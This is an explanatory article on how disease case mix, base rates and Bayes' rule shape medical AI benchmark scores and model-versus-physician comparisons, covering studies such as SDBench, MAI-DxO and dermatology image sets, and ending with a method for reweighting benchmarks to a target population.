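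Hager and colleagues could not use GPT-4 because of rules on patient data, so they tested Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and models derived from it. Some of these had matched ChatGPT on medical exam questions. When given all the information, the three general-purpose models averaged 59% to 68% on the four diseases. When they had to request examinations and tests themselves, they averaged 46% to 55%. The patients and diseases were the same, so again a difference in case mix cannot explain the drop.

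These results are now mainly of historical interest. Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, reran the full-information test with newer models, which scored between 82% and 90%. They also built a larger test, with 10,000 patients and 19 diseases, in which the model must request the information. The table compares the strongest and weakest models on the larger test.

| Model | Full information, 4 diseases | Requesting information, 19 diseases |
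|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.7% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 82.0% | 51.3% |

The gap widens from 7 points on the first test to 37 on the second. The larger test differs in both the diseases and the task, so these figures don't separate the two effects. Qwen3.5 2B repeated many of its requests, which suggests that the task caused at least part of its poor performance.

The larger test still simplifies emergency department diagnosis. The model gets the list of 19 possible diagnoses, and Schwethelm and colleagues kept only patients whose records contained enough evidence for a diagnosis. Nine diseases have 730 or 731 cases each, so pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, counts as much as pneumonia, which is far more common.

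### Skin photographs

Public dermatology image sets have too few severe cases to represent hospital work. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, tested five models on three public sets and on Yale consultations in which hospital doctors had asked a dermatologist for advice. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, the best of the five. Top-3 accuracy is the share of cases in which the right diagnosis was among the model's three suggestions.

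| Image set | Severe cases | Top-3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SCIN (photographs from web users) | 18.5% | 48.6% |
| DermNet (online reference site) | 19.6% | 42.3% |
| Fitzpatrick17k (online atlases) | 19.1% | 32.4% |
| Yale consultations, images only | 44.0% | 24.7% |
| Yale consultations, images and doctor's note | 44.0% | 38.9% |

GPT-4.1 did best on SCIN, whose makers recruited ordinary people through search advertisements, and worst on the hospital patients. Its results on the two sets made from reference material were in between. Real cases can therefore be easier or harder than teaching cases, depending on where they come from.

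Yale's larger share of severe cases explains little of the drop in accuracy there. From images alone, GPT-4.1 got 28.6% of the non-severe consultations right and 19.5% of the severe ones. If only 19% of the consultations had been severe, as in the public sets, its accuracy would have been about 27% instead of 24.7%. The extra severe cases account for roughly 2 points of a drop that ranges from 8 to 24 points, depending on the public set. MedGemma-4B, a small Google model, did a little better on severe cases, so the extra ones would have raised its score slightly. Its accuracy still fell from between 20% and 40% on the public sets to 13% at Yale.

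Missing information matters more. Adding the referring doctor's note raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 14 points, to almost its DermNet level. Accuracy reached 46.6% when the note already suggested a diagnosis. With purely descriptive notes it reached 32.2%, compared with 23.5% on the same cases from images alone. However, the descriptive notes also led GPT-4.1 to miss about a third of the cases it had got right from the images.

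In one study, though, disease mix may explain most or all of the gap. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, tested a Google image classifier on patients at Stanford's clinics. Its top-3 accuracy was 82.6% on new cases from the same sources as its training data and 73.6% on photographs by Stanford's clinicians. Stanford's patients had more skin infections and fewer cases of acne, eczema and moles. Rikhye and colleagues then resampled each set to match the other's mix of diseases.

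| | Training sources' disease mix | Stanford's disease mix |
|---|---|---|
| Cases from the training sources | 82.6% | 78.9% |
| Stanford cases, clinicians' photographs | 83.6% | 73.6% |

Case mix accounts for 3.7 of the 9 points when the calculation starts from the training sources' cases, and for 10 points, slightly more than the whole gap, when it starts from Stanford's. The exact figures are uncertain because the resampled Stanford set has only 500 cases, with a confidence interval from 78.7% to 87.8%.

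The mix probably matters more here than in RadM-Bench for two reasons. Rikhye and colleagues matched the sets on types of skin disease, which captures more of the difference than dividing diseases into rare and common. The classifier was also prone to favour diseases that were common in its training data. Adjusting its output to Stanford's mix, with the same photographs and no retraining, raised its accuracy by 4 points on clinicians' photographs and by 8 on patients' own.

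## Does a rare-heavy test favour the model over the doctor?

A test full of rare diseases can widen a model's lead over a doctor even if it hardly changes the model's own score, because the doctor's score may fall. The lead is a weighted average of the leads on each disease:

lead = Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − dᵢ)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gets 80% of cases right whether they are rare or common, while a general practitioner gets 75% of common cases right but only 30% of rare ones. If 5% of the cases are rare, the doctor scores 73% and the model leads by 7 points. If 45% are rare, the doctor scores 55% and the lead grows to 25 points. The model scores 80% both times, so readers can't tell from its score alone that the case mix affects its lead.

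Generalists have good reason to be weaker on rare diseases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), gives the example of a family doctor who suspects cancer and refers the patient to a specialist, who orders the advanced tests and makes the diagnosis. A language model is trained on text from every specialty and has no such division of labour. Nori and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect one doctor to master the range of cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and ask whether the fair comparison for a model is a single physician or a whole hospital team.

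### Microsoft's journal cases and emergency cases

The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) uses 304 consecutive cases published between 2017 and 2025 in a New England Journal of Medicine series that favours unusual and instructive patients. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to low blood sugar in a newborn caused by a hormone-producing tumour. A doctor or model starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis.

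A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case and reveals only what the participant asks for. If the published case doesn't include a requested result, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible one, because "not available" would hint that the participant was on the wrong track. A second model, the Judge, grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means that any error would have little effect on treatment.

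In Microsoft's own system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), one language model plays a panel of five doctors with different roles. In the 2025 version, it scored up to 85.5%. The 21 generalists who took the test averaged 19.9% on the 56 newest cases, but they were not allowed to look anything up. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asked whether the system was "finding zebras, not recognising horses", meaning diagnosing rare diseases rather than common ones.

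A new version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, partly answers that question. It lets physicians use reference materials and adds a second set of cases from the emergency department database MIMIC-IV-ED. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes these cases as common emergency visits. The table shows the results that accompany Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

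| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard journal cases | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

MAI-DxO's lead over the physicians is 14 points smaller on the emergency cases. MAI-DxO scored 3 points lower on those cases, and the physicians scored 11 points higher. Anyone who compared only MAI-DxO's two scores would conclude that the choice of cases made almost no difference.

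Whether doctors can use references affects the comparison as much as the choice of cases does. 박 (2026) reports in the Korean news story *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that physicians without references got 22% of the journal cases right, and those who could use textbooks and web searches got 36%. Letting doctors look things up therefore cut the model's lead from 61 points to 47, the same 14-point drop as the switch to emergency cases.

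Even with references, the physicians could not refer a baffling patient to someone else, as they normally would, because SDBench allows only questions, tests and a diagnosis. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that the doctors were not specialists working together, and 박 reports the same objection from the technology site TechCrunch. The 47-point lead is a fair measure of how much better MAI-DxO does on such cases than a generalist working alone, but it is little evidence of how MAI-DxO compares with the hospital teams that usually handle them.

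The design also makes rare diseases particularly hard for someone who doesn't know them. The Gatekeeper reveals a decisive finding only if the participant orders the exact test for it. A doctor who has never heard of a disease is unlikely to order its confirmatory test, and so may never see the most useful evidence in the case.

The journal cases also favour the model because none of the patients turn out to be healthy or to have something harmless. Nori and colleagues say that they therefore couldn't measure false positives. Recognising that a patient has nothing serious is a large part of a general practitioner's skill, but these cases don't test it. Ordering many tests also carries little risk of a false alarm here. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 on its own incurred costs of about $7,900 per case, compared with about $3,000 for the doctors. MAI-DxO's lead did not depend on such spending,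 however, since one configuration scored 79.9% at about $2,400 per case.

### Patients from a real emergency department

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared OpenAI's o1 with two physicians on 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Harvard teaching hospital in Boston. The model and the physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three stages: the nurse's first assessment (triage), the emergency doctor's examination, and admission to a ward or intensive care. They worked from what staff had written in the patient's record at each stage. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them.

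| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Each percentage is the share of patients for whom the list included the exact diagnosis or a very close one. News coverage such as Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reported 67% against 55%, the figures for o1 and the better physician at triage. At that stage, o1 was right for 51 patients and the physician for 42. By the admission stage, the difference had shrunk to two patients. The differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages.

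In their preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected 80 cases over two weeks, but only from emergency patients whom the hospital then admitted to general medicine or the medical intensive care unit. The sample leaves out patients who went home, as most visitors to American emergency departments do, and those who went to surgery or another specialty. The cases are routine, but they represent medical admissions rather than emergency visits in general.

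The doctors suit this sample better than Microsoft's doctors suit the journal cases. Both physicians in this study were internal medicine specialists, who ordinarily look after patients admitted to general medicine. But neither was an emergency doctor, and both gave second opinions from text, without seeing the patient. Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency staff care less about naming the disease than about how urgent the case is, what to do immediately and whether to admit the patient.

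It is hard to tell from 76 patients which diseases produced the lead. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objects that the study doesn't analyse where the model fails, for example on atypical presentations. Splitting the patients into rare and common diseases probably wouldn't help, because the rare group would be too small. If 14.5% of them had a rare disease, as Eiz AlDin and colleagues found in a sample from MIMIC-IV, that group would have only 11 patients.

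### Why the lead shrinks

The model's leads of 47 points on journal cases and 33 on emergency cases are on the same scale, but its lead of 12 to 17 points at triage in Boston is not. Brodeur and colleagues tested an older model in Boston and accepted any of five suggestions, whereas Microsoft's test allows one final diagnosis. The three leads together therefore don't show that the model's advantage shrinks as cases become more ordinary. The two studies also don't sample different hospitals, because the patients in MIMIC-IV-ED came to Beth Israel Deaconess too.

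The drop from 47 to 33 points would be expected if generalists are weaker on rare diseases, and the mix of diseases could explain all of the physicians' improvement. If 45% of the journal cases are rare, as in MedR-Bench, and 14.5% of the emergency cases are, then physicians who are about 36 points less accurate on rare diseases than on common ones would score 11 points higher on the emergency cases. A gap of that size is plausible for generalists, but neither the gap nor the two percentages come from Microsoft's cases.

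Difficulty is an equally good explanation, because a common disease with a misleading presentation can be as hard to diagnose as a rare one. The physicians may have done better on the emergency cases because the presentations were more typical. That would still be an effect of case mix in the broad sense, but matching the share of rare diseases would not reproduce it.

The amount of available information also differs, and this probably has the opposite effect. In the Boston study, o1's lead over the better physician fell from 12 points at triage to 3 at admission. (Its lead over the other physician went from 17 to 20 and then to 12.) Case mix cannot explain that fall, because the patients were the same at all three stages. More information seems to have helped the doctors catch up. The journal's cases have fuller investigations than most emergency records, which should have made the lead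 on them smaller, but it was larger. The effect of rarity and difficulty may therefore be greater than 14 points. This argument is weaker for Microsoft's test, where the doctors see only the results they request.

MAI-DxO's score on the journal cases could also be too high if the underlying models' training data included them. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this with an earlier model, o1-preview, on 143 cases from the same series. It listed the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% of those published later. The difference is not statistically significant, but judging from the percentages, only 34 cases fall in the later group, so the check could easily miss a 10-point advantage. The 2026 version of MAI-DxO did best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to IT之家, and the training data for these newer models could include more of the 304 cases.

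### Why the lead does not vanish

Rare diseases cannot account for all of the 33-point lead on emergency cases unless they make up a far larger share of those cases than seems likely. Suppose again that 14.5% of the cases are rare and, at the extreme, that MAI-DxO got all of them right and the physicians got all of them wrong. The rare cases would then contribute 14.5 points. The other 18.5 points would have to come from the remaining 85.5% of cases, so MAI-DxO would still lead by about 22 points on common diseases (18.5 ÷ 0.855). A smaller lead on the rare cases would imply a larger one on the common cases.

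The same arithmetic puts the physicians' accuracy on common diseases at 55% at most, which is surprisingly low for conditions that doctors see all the time. The test format is probably part of the reason, because the doctors type questions to a computer and cannot look at the patient. Requiring a single diagnosis also lowers their accuracy. The two physicians in Boston reached 79% and 70% by the time of admission, when they had most of the record to read and could name five possibilities. MAI-DxO's lead on ordinary emergency cases is therefore real within the simulation, but some of it may reflect how well the model and the doctors work with text.

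Models don't always outperform doctors on teaching cases either. Brodeur and colleagues also used 18 cases from NEJM Healer, a set of virtual patients for training doctors, to count how many dangerous, "cannot-miss" diagnoses each participant listed at triage. The model o1-preview listed a median of 92%, not significantly more than experienced physicians or trainees. With so few cases, the comparison could miss a moderate difference. But Nori and colleagues consider the Healer cases easier than the journal's, and a model has little room to do better when physicians already list most of the dangerous diagnoses.

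In general practice too, a model's lead cannot exceed the share of patients whom the doctor gets wrong. If a doctor is right about 90% of patients, even a perfect model would lead by only 10 percentage points. Neither Microsoft's emergency cases nor the Boston admissions can show how often general practitioners are right about the coughs, sore throats and blood pressure checks that make up their usual work.

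## Can a model score well and still misjudge how common diseases are?

A model can do well on a benchmark full of rare diseases and still suggest rare diseases far too often in a clinic. Such a benchmark has few or no patients for whom a rare diagnosis would be a false alarm. The prompt in *RareBench* (2024) describes each case as a "rare disease patient" and instructs the model to list the ten most likely diagnoses. All the patients have rare diseases, so a model that suggested rare diseases for everyone would lose no marks for doing so. The same habit would lower a model's score somewhat in MedR-Bench, where 55% of the cases are common diseases, but the share of patients without a rare disease is much larger in an ordinary clinic.

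### Bayes' rule

Whether a rare disease is the best explanation for a patient's symptoms depends partly on its base rate, which is how common it is among the patients in question before anyone considers their findings. Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the findings. For two competing diagnoses:

odds after the findings = odds before the findings × likelihood ratio

Here the likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the findings are under the rare disease as under the common one.

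Suppose a patient has either a rare disease or a common one, and the findings are ten times as likely under the rare disease as under the common one. If a test set has equal numbers of both diseases, the odds of the rare disease start at 1 to 1 and end at 10 to 1, so its probability is 10/11, or 91%. If a clinic sees one patient with the rare disease for every 99 with the common one, the odds start at 1 to 99 and end at 10 to 99, so the probability is 10/109, or about 9%.

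A model that always named the rare disease for these findings would therefore be right 91% of the time on the test set but only 9% of the time in the clinic. This can happen under pure label shift, where the frequency of each disease changes but the way it presents does not. In MedR-Bench, which has 45 rare cases for every 55 common ones, a rare disease would be the better guess if the findings were about 1.2 times as likely under it as under a common one. In the clinic, they would have to be more than 99 times as likely.

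Similar accuracy on common and rare diseases does not prove that a system handles base rates well. *MoBayes* (2026) describes a program that pairs a small language model with tables of how often each disease causes each symptom. On a benchmark of 49 diseases, it scored about the same on the most common third as on the rarest third, while GPT-5.4 on its own did much worse on the rarest third. *MoBayes* attributes this partly to the tables, which ignore how common each disease is. The tables should ignore it, because Bayes' rule brings in the base rate separately. But a program that treated all 49 diseases as equally common would also tend to score similarly on common and rare diseases, and it would raise many false alarms in a clinic.

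### Predictive value

The same rule applies when the question is whether a patient has one particular disease. Besides sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom a test or model flags), two quantities describe how well it answers:

- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease.

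Predictive value depends on prevalence even when sensitivity and specificity stay fixed:

predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The table applies this to 1,000 patients, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

| Prevalence | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Predictive value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
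| 45% | 405 | 27.5 | 94% | 93% |
| 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 49% | 95% |
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% | 95% |

Accuracy rises slightly as prevalence falls, because the model is a little better at identifying healthy people than ill ones, but its positive predictive value falls sharply. At 1% prevalence, more than five people get a false alarm for each person whose disease the model finds.

Each false alarm can put someone who doesn't have the disease through blood tests, a scan or a biopsy, and weeks of worry. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* gives the example of a suspected fracture of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. If 5% of such patients have a fracture, and a CT scan has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 75%, a positive scan raises the probability of a fracture to only about 15%. Out of 100 patients, the scan would correctly flag about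 four and wrongly flag about 24. Surgeons who overlook this may treat fractures that don't exist or miss the real cause of the pain.

Doctors can't be relied on to correct a model's false alarms, because many make the same mistake. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard example of breast screening. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those with a positive mammogram have it. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* cites an experiment in which 79% of 160 gynaecologists got a problem of this kind wrong.

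False alarms also add up across diseases. *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (2025) describes a model that picks candidates from 575 rare diseases and passes them to a larger general-purpose model to consider. If a model wrongly suggested each of the 575 diseases to 1 in 1,000 patients, and these errors were independent, 44% of patients would get at least one false suggestion. A suggestion usually does less harm than a positive test because a doctor can dismiss an unlikely item on a list, but a member of the public using a chatbot may find that harder.

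No study appears to have measured how often current models suggest rare diseases, unprompted, for patients with ordinary complaints. The evidence is indirect and concerns whether models know how common diseases are and whether they use that knowledge.

### Do models know how common diseases are?

*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this question, compared models with their training text. It counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for six racial or ethnic groups and three genders in the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text that developers have used to train open models. It then measured the probability that various models assigned to sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", and used the results to rank the groups for each disease. Official US survey data allowed a comparison with real prevalence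 for 15 of the diseases.

White people were the most frequently mentioned group for 87 of the 89 diseases, but in the survey data, Indigenous people often had the highest prevalence. The models' rankings matched the real ones no better than chance. On a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), the median agreement for widely used open models was −0.05, and the highest was 0.33. Models trained only on the Pile usually agreed better with its word counts than with real prevalence. Further training on medical text or human feedback didn't correct the mismatch with real prevalence.

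These results concern who gets a disease, not which diseases are common. A model could rank the groups wrongly for every disease and still correctly rate high blood pressure as far more common than lupus. The counts are also noisy, because "white" in "white blood cells" counts as a mention of white people. The probability a model assigns to a sentence is also not an estimate of prevalence. Still, doctors use a patient's sex and background to judge how likely a disease is, so such errors could distort a diagnosis.

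Newer models still misjudge the demographics of patients with a given disease. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 descriptions of US patients with 18 conditions. The share of Black patients was too high by a median of 44 percentage points for o3-mini and 31 for DeepSeek-R1. o3-mini was off by more than 20 points for at least one racial group in 14 of the 18 conditions, and DeepSeek-R1 in 16, compared with 12 for GPT-4 in an earlier study. Sex ratios can be just as far off. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, GPT-4 made 90% of its heart failure patients male, although only about half of real patients are. GPT-4o did somewhat better.

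Docking and colleagues suggest that the models may have been describing typical patients rather than a representative sample. If so, the models may have learned the true proportions but not applied them when writing cases. Either way, a benchmark whose cases are written by a model will include too many stereotypical patients.

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović et al., 2025) tested models' knowledge of US statistics more broadly, using ten national datasets that include surveys of diabetes, blood pressure and asthma. One method was to ask a model repeatedly whether a person of a given description has some characteristic, then compare the mix of answers with the survey. The models did poorly overall. But this method can underestimate a model's knowledge. If 10% of people like the one described have diabetes, "no" is the best answer every time, but a model that always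 gives it will appear to put the rate at zero.

An exam score reveals little about whether a model can judge how common diseases are, because a method with no data on prevalence can match a language model's score. *Counting Clues* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applied Bayes' rule to 719 diagnosis questions from MedQA using only word counts. It used how often a disease appears in a body of training text as the disease's base rate, and the share of those mentions that are near a symptom as the probability of that symptom in patients with the disease. This method answered 46.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.1% for OLMo 7B, a small language model trained on the same text, and 20% for guessing. The two methods mostly got different questions right, so OLMo was not simply counting words. Current models score far higher on MedQA, but the result shows that mentions in text can substitute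 for prevalence data on an exam.

### Do models use base rates?

Models can apply Bayes' rule when a question supplies the numbers. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 five problems that 553 US clinicians had already answered in a survey. One problem was purely a calculation, and the correct probability of disease after a positive test was 2%. GPT-4's median answer was 2%, while the clinicians' was 95%.

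The other four problems described patients, so the model had to supply the base rate itself. Brodeur and colleagues later gave the same problems to o1-preview. The table shows median estimates of the probability of disease, in percent, beside reference ranges from the medical literature.

| Case | Reference | GPT-4 | o1-preview | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before the test | 25–42 | 72 | 70 | 80 |
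| Pneumonia, after a positive result | 46–65 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Breast cancer, before the test | 0.2–0.3 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 5 |
| Breast cancer, after a positive result | 3–9 | 7.8 | 2.8 | 50 |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, before the test | 1–4.4 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, after a positive result | 2–11 | 69 | 11 | 70 |
| Urinary infection, before the test | 0–1 | 26 | 15 | 20 |
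| Urinary infection, after a positive result | 0–8.3 | 90 | 90 | 80 |

Both models did well on breast cancer, a much-discussed example of Bayes' rule. In the heart case, GPT-4 started with a good base rate but then raised its estimate too much. Going from 2.5% to 69% implies a likelihood ratio of about 86, whereas the reference ranges imply 2 to 3. The estimates from o1-preview imply a ratio of about 2.

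The urinary case is partly a trick. Its wording treated the bacteria in the patient's urine as an infection, but the patient had no symptoms, so it was not one. Some clinicians noticed this, but GPT-4 missed it, and o1-preview's 90% suggests that it did too.

An accuracy score would reveal only some of these errors. GPT-4 would get a yes-or-no question about whether the patient has heart disease wrong, because its estimate of 69% is above 50% and the true probability is below. The score would not reveal the error on pneumonia, since pneumonia is a reasonable answer whether the probability is 55% or 95%. It would also miss o1-preview's pre-test estimate of 15% for a urinary infection, where the true figure is at most 1%, although a doctor who believed that estimate might order an unnecessary test.

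Both of these models are old, but newer ones may have a similar weakness. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, five current models got almost full marks, and their errors were concentrated in questions that require Bayes' rule or concern changing scientific knowledge. Models from different developers gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions. If a test has only a few such questions, a model can fail all of them and still get an excellent score.

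The best evidence that a model adjusts its own base rates comes from an experiment that varied the stated setting and kept the findings fixed. *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance* (Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the histories and image captions of 322 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology*. When the prompt mentioned no setting, the model's three suggested diagnoses included the right one in 64.9% of cases. This rose to 70.2% when the prompt said that the cases came from a quiz, where rare diseases and unusual presentations are more likely, and fell to 59.9% when it said that the patients had come to a primary care clinic. In one case, a woman with a contraceptive coil had a rare bacterial infection of the pelvis. Claude named that infection when told the case came from a quiz, but otherwise put ordinary pelvic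 inflammatory disease first.

Fukushima and colleagues liken the false primary care setting to an attack that plants false information in a model's training data. But Claude responded sensibly, because a common disease is the better guess in primary care. Claude scored lowest on the quiz with the instructions that best describe an ordinary clinic. A model can therefore lose points on this kind of benchmark for using the right base rates.

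The experiment was limited to one model and one run of each prompt. The quiz prompt also encouraged Claude to answer correctly, described the kinds of cases to expect, and might have helped Claude recall published answers. Because all the cases came from the quiz, the results show that Claude shifted in the right direction but not whether it shifted far enough. Running the same three prompts on routine cases would help answer that.

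Other cues can change a model's advice when they shouldn't. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), a model assessed the same symptoms 30 times in each of six languages. It recommended the emergency room in 30% of runs in English and Arabic but never in Hindi or Japanese, even though its severity ratings were almost identical in all six. The title attributes this difference to the model inferring a location from the language.

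Models' probability estimates can be much worse for real patients than for written cases. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tested two open models, both now well behind the best, on the laboratory results and vital signs of 660 hospital patients. Of these patients, 43% had sepsis, 16% an irregular heartbeat and 11% heart failure. When asked for the probability of each condition, the models gave ill patients a higher figure than healthy ones only about half the time, no better than chance. Llama 3 70B's probabilities for heart failure were off by an average of 77 percentage points, and since only 11% of patients had the condition, it must have greatly overestimated the risk for most of them. Adding each patient's sex to the description cut the error to 1 point, so the estimates depended heavily on small changes to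 the prompt. A conventional program trained on the same data did better on all three conditions.

### Errors that do not show up in a score

Even a model that can tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones may flag far too many people. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, asked four open models whether each of 768 women was at high or low risk of diabetes. The researchers could use the models' internal activity to separate the women who developed diabetes from the others about as well as standard statistical programs do. But by default, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 88% of the women who developed diabetes as high-risk and 51% of those who didn't. At these rates, if 10% of a clinic's patients were going to develop diabetes, only 16% of the patients it flagged would develop it.

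Researchers often measure how well a model ranks patients by risk, but that measure cannot reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on the model's threshold for calling a patient positive. Liu and colleagues also could not reliably move that threshold with instructions. They told the models, in three wordings, that missing a case was up to 20 times as bad as a false alarm, or the reverse. The answers shifted as they should in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording.

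Scores for diagnostic work can also ignore excessive testing. Brodeur and colleagues asked o1-preview which tests to order next in cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two physicians graded the plans from 0 to 2, and 87.5% received the top grade. The scale had no explicit deduction for unnecessary tests. For a patient with suspected Crohn's disease, an inflammatory bowel disease, o1-preview proposed about 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy to check for leukaemia. The hospital's first test was a CT scan of the bowel.

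Scoring only the final diagnosis doesn't measure how a model handles uncertainty before reaching it. A study in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026 tested 21 models on 29 written cases and also scored their lists of possible diagnoses, choice of tests, and treatment, according to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis*. Succi, one of the researchers, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the models were often much better at the final diagnosis than at keeping a broad list of possibilities. A model that settles on one disease too early may still get full marks for its final diagnosis if the case description eventually includes the decisive test result.

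The newest models can estimate well how likely their own answers are to be correct. When Madrid-García and colleagues asked GPT-6 Sol how confident it was, every answer it rated at least 90% likely to be correct was correct. These included almost all of its exam answers and 44% (about 23) of its answers to the 52 rheumatology case descriptions. With no errors in 23 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 12%. The smaller models that the researchers ran on their own computers gave probabilities that barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

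A model that is well calibrated on one set of cases may be poorly calibrated on another. Rare diseases are common among the case descriptions, so a model that confidently diagnoses one in that set is often right. By the arithmetic above, findings that justify 91% confidence in a rare disease when it is as common as the competing diagnosis justify only 9% when there is one case of it for every 99 of the other. Madrid-García and colleagues found that calibration differed between the exam and the case descriptions, and say that anyone using such a model must choose and check its confidence threshold for each clinical task.

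## How can an existing benchmark be reweighted?

Reweighting corrects a benchmark's disease shares without any new questions. Questions on under-represented diseases count for more and questions on over-represented ones for less, so that the weighted set has the target population's mix. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification, and machine-learning researchers call the weights importance weights. It takes five steps:

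1. Name the target population, such as adults who visit general practitioners in one country.
2. Assign every question to a disease or a broader category.
3. Find each category's share of the target population's visits.
4. Divide that target share by the category's share of the benchmark. The result is the weight of each question in the category.
5. Calculate the weighted accuracy and its margin of error.

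In the earlier notation, cᵢ is a disease's share in the clinic, bᵢ its share of the benchmark and pᵢ the model's accuracy on it in the benchmark:

weight = cᵢ ÷ bᵢ

weighted accuracy = Σ cᵢpᵢ

Suppose that 450 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions are about rare diseases, but only 10% of cases in the target population are rare. Each rare question gets a weight of 0.10 ÷ 0.45 = 0.22, and each common one gets 0.90 ÷ 0.55 = 1.64. Model A from the earlier example, which is better on rare diseases, falls from 74.5% to 71%. Model B, which is better on common ones, rises from 71% to 78% and now scores higher than Model A.

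### Sorting the questions

Few benchmarks label their questions by disease, but a language model can do most of the sorting. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) used an open OpenAI model to sort 7,906 questions from MedQA and two other benchmarks into 11 topics from the outline of the US licensing exam's first part, then drew 100 questions from each topic. Equal numbers help with reweighting because no topic is short of questions. But the unweighted average over the 11 topics doesn't reflect the case mix of any real group of patients, and visit surveys don't report data by exam topic.

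Starting from the categories in the target data is safer. Alaa and colleagues gave a model the same classification prompt for MedQA questions and for 100 inpatient and 100 outpatient notes, so the questions and notes were sorted into the same categories. They sorted by the doctor's main task, such as diagnosis or treatment, but the approach would work for diseases too. Sorting by disease would need far more notes, because a disease found in 10 of 100 notes could easily have a true share of 5% or 17%.

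Some questions fit more than one category. A MedQA question about a man with signs of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis asks for a gene, so it could count as neurology or genetics. Benchmark makers need a rule for categorizing such questions, and doctors should check a sample of the labels.

### Where the target shares come from

The main sources of target shares count different things:

| Source | What it counts | Main problems |
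|---|---|---|
| Visit surveys | Visits to doctors' offices | Few records of any rare disease; often only the main diagnosis |
| Hospital records and insurance claims | Stays or claims | Staff choose codes partly for billing; many rare diseases have no code of their own |
| Burden studies | People who have a disease | No information on how often they see a doctor |

The choice of target can change the weights a great deal. In the internists' recertification exam, each question on high blood pressure would get a weight of 7.3 if the target were office visits and just under 1 if it were hospital stays.

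Prevalence figures need converting before they can stand in for visits. Osteoarthritis is about 34 times as common as rheumatoid arthritis, but if people with rheumatoid arthritis saw a doctor about it four times as often, osteoarthritis would account for only 8.5 times as many visits. (Burden studies also count deaths and years of disability. Using those would weight diseases by harm, which the section on whether a benchmark should match prevalence discusses.)

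Visit surveys avoid the conversion but are too small for rare diseases. The survey ABIM's researchers used has 13,832 visits, so a disease that accounts for 0.1% of visits would appear about 14 times, and chance alone could move that count to about 7 or 21. Hospital databases are larger, but counting their diagnosis codes will miss many patients with rare diseases or put them in a broader category.

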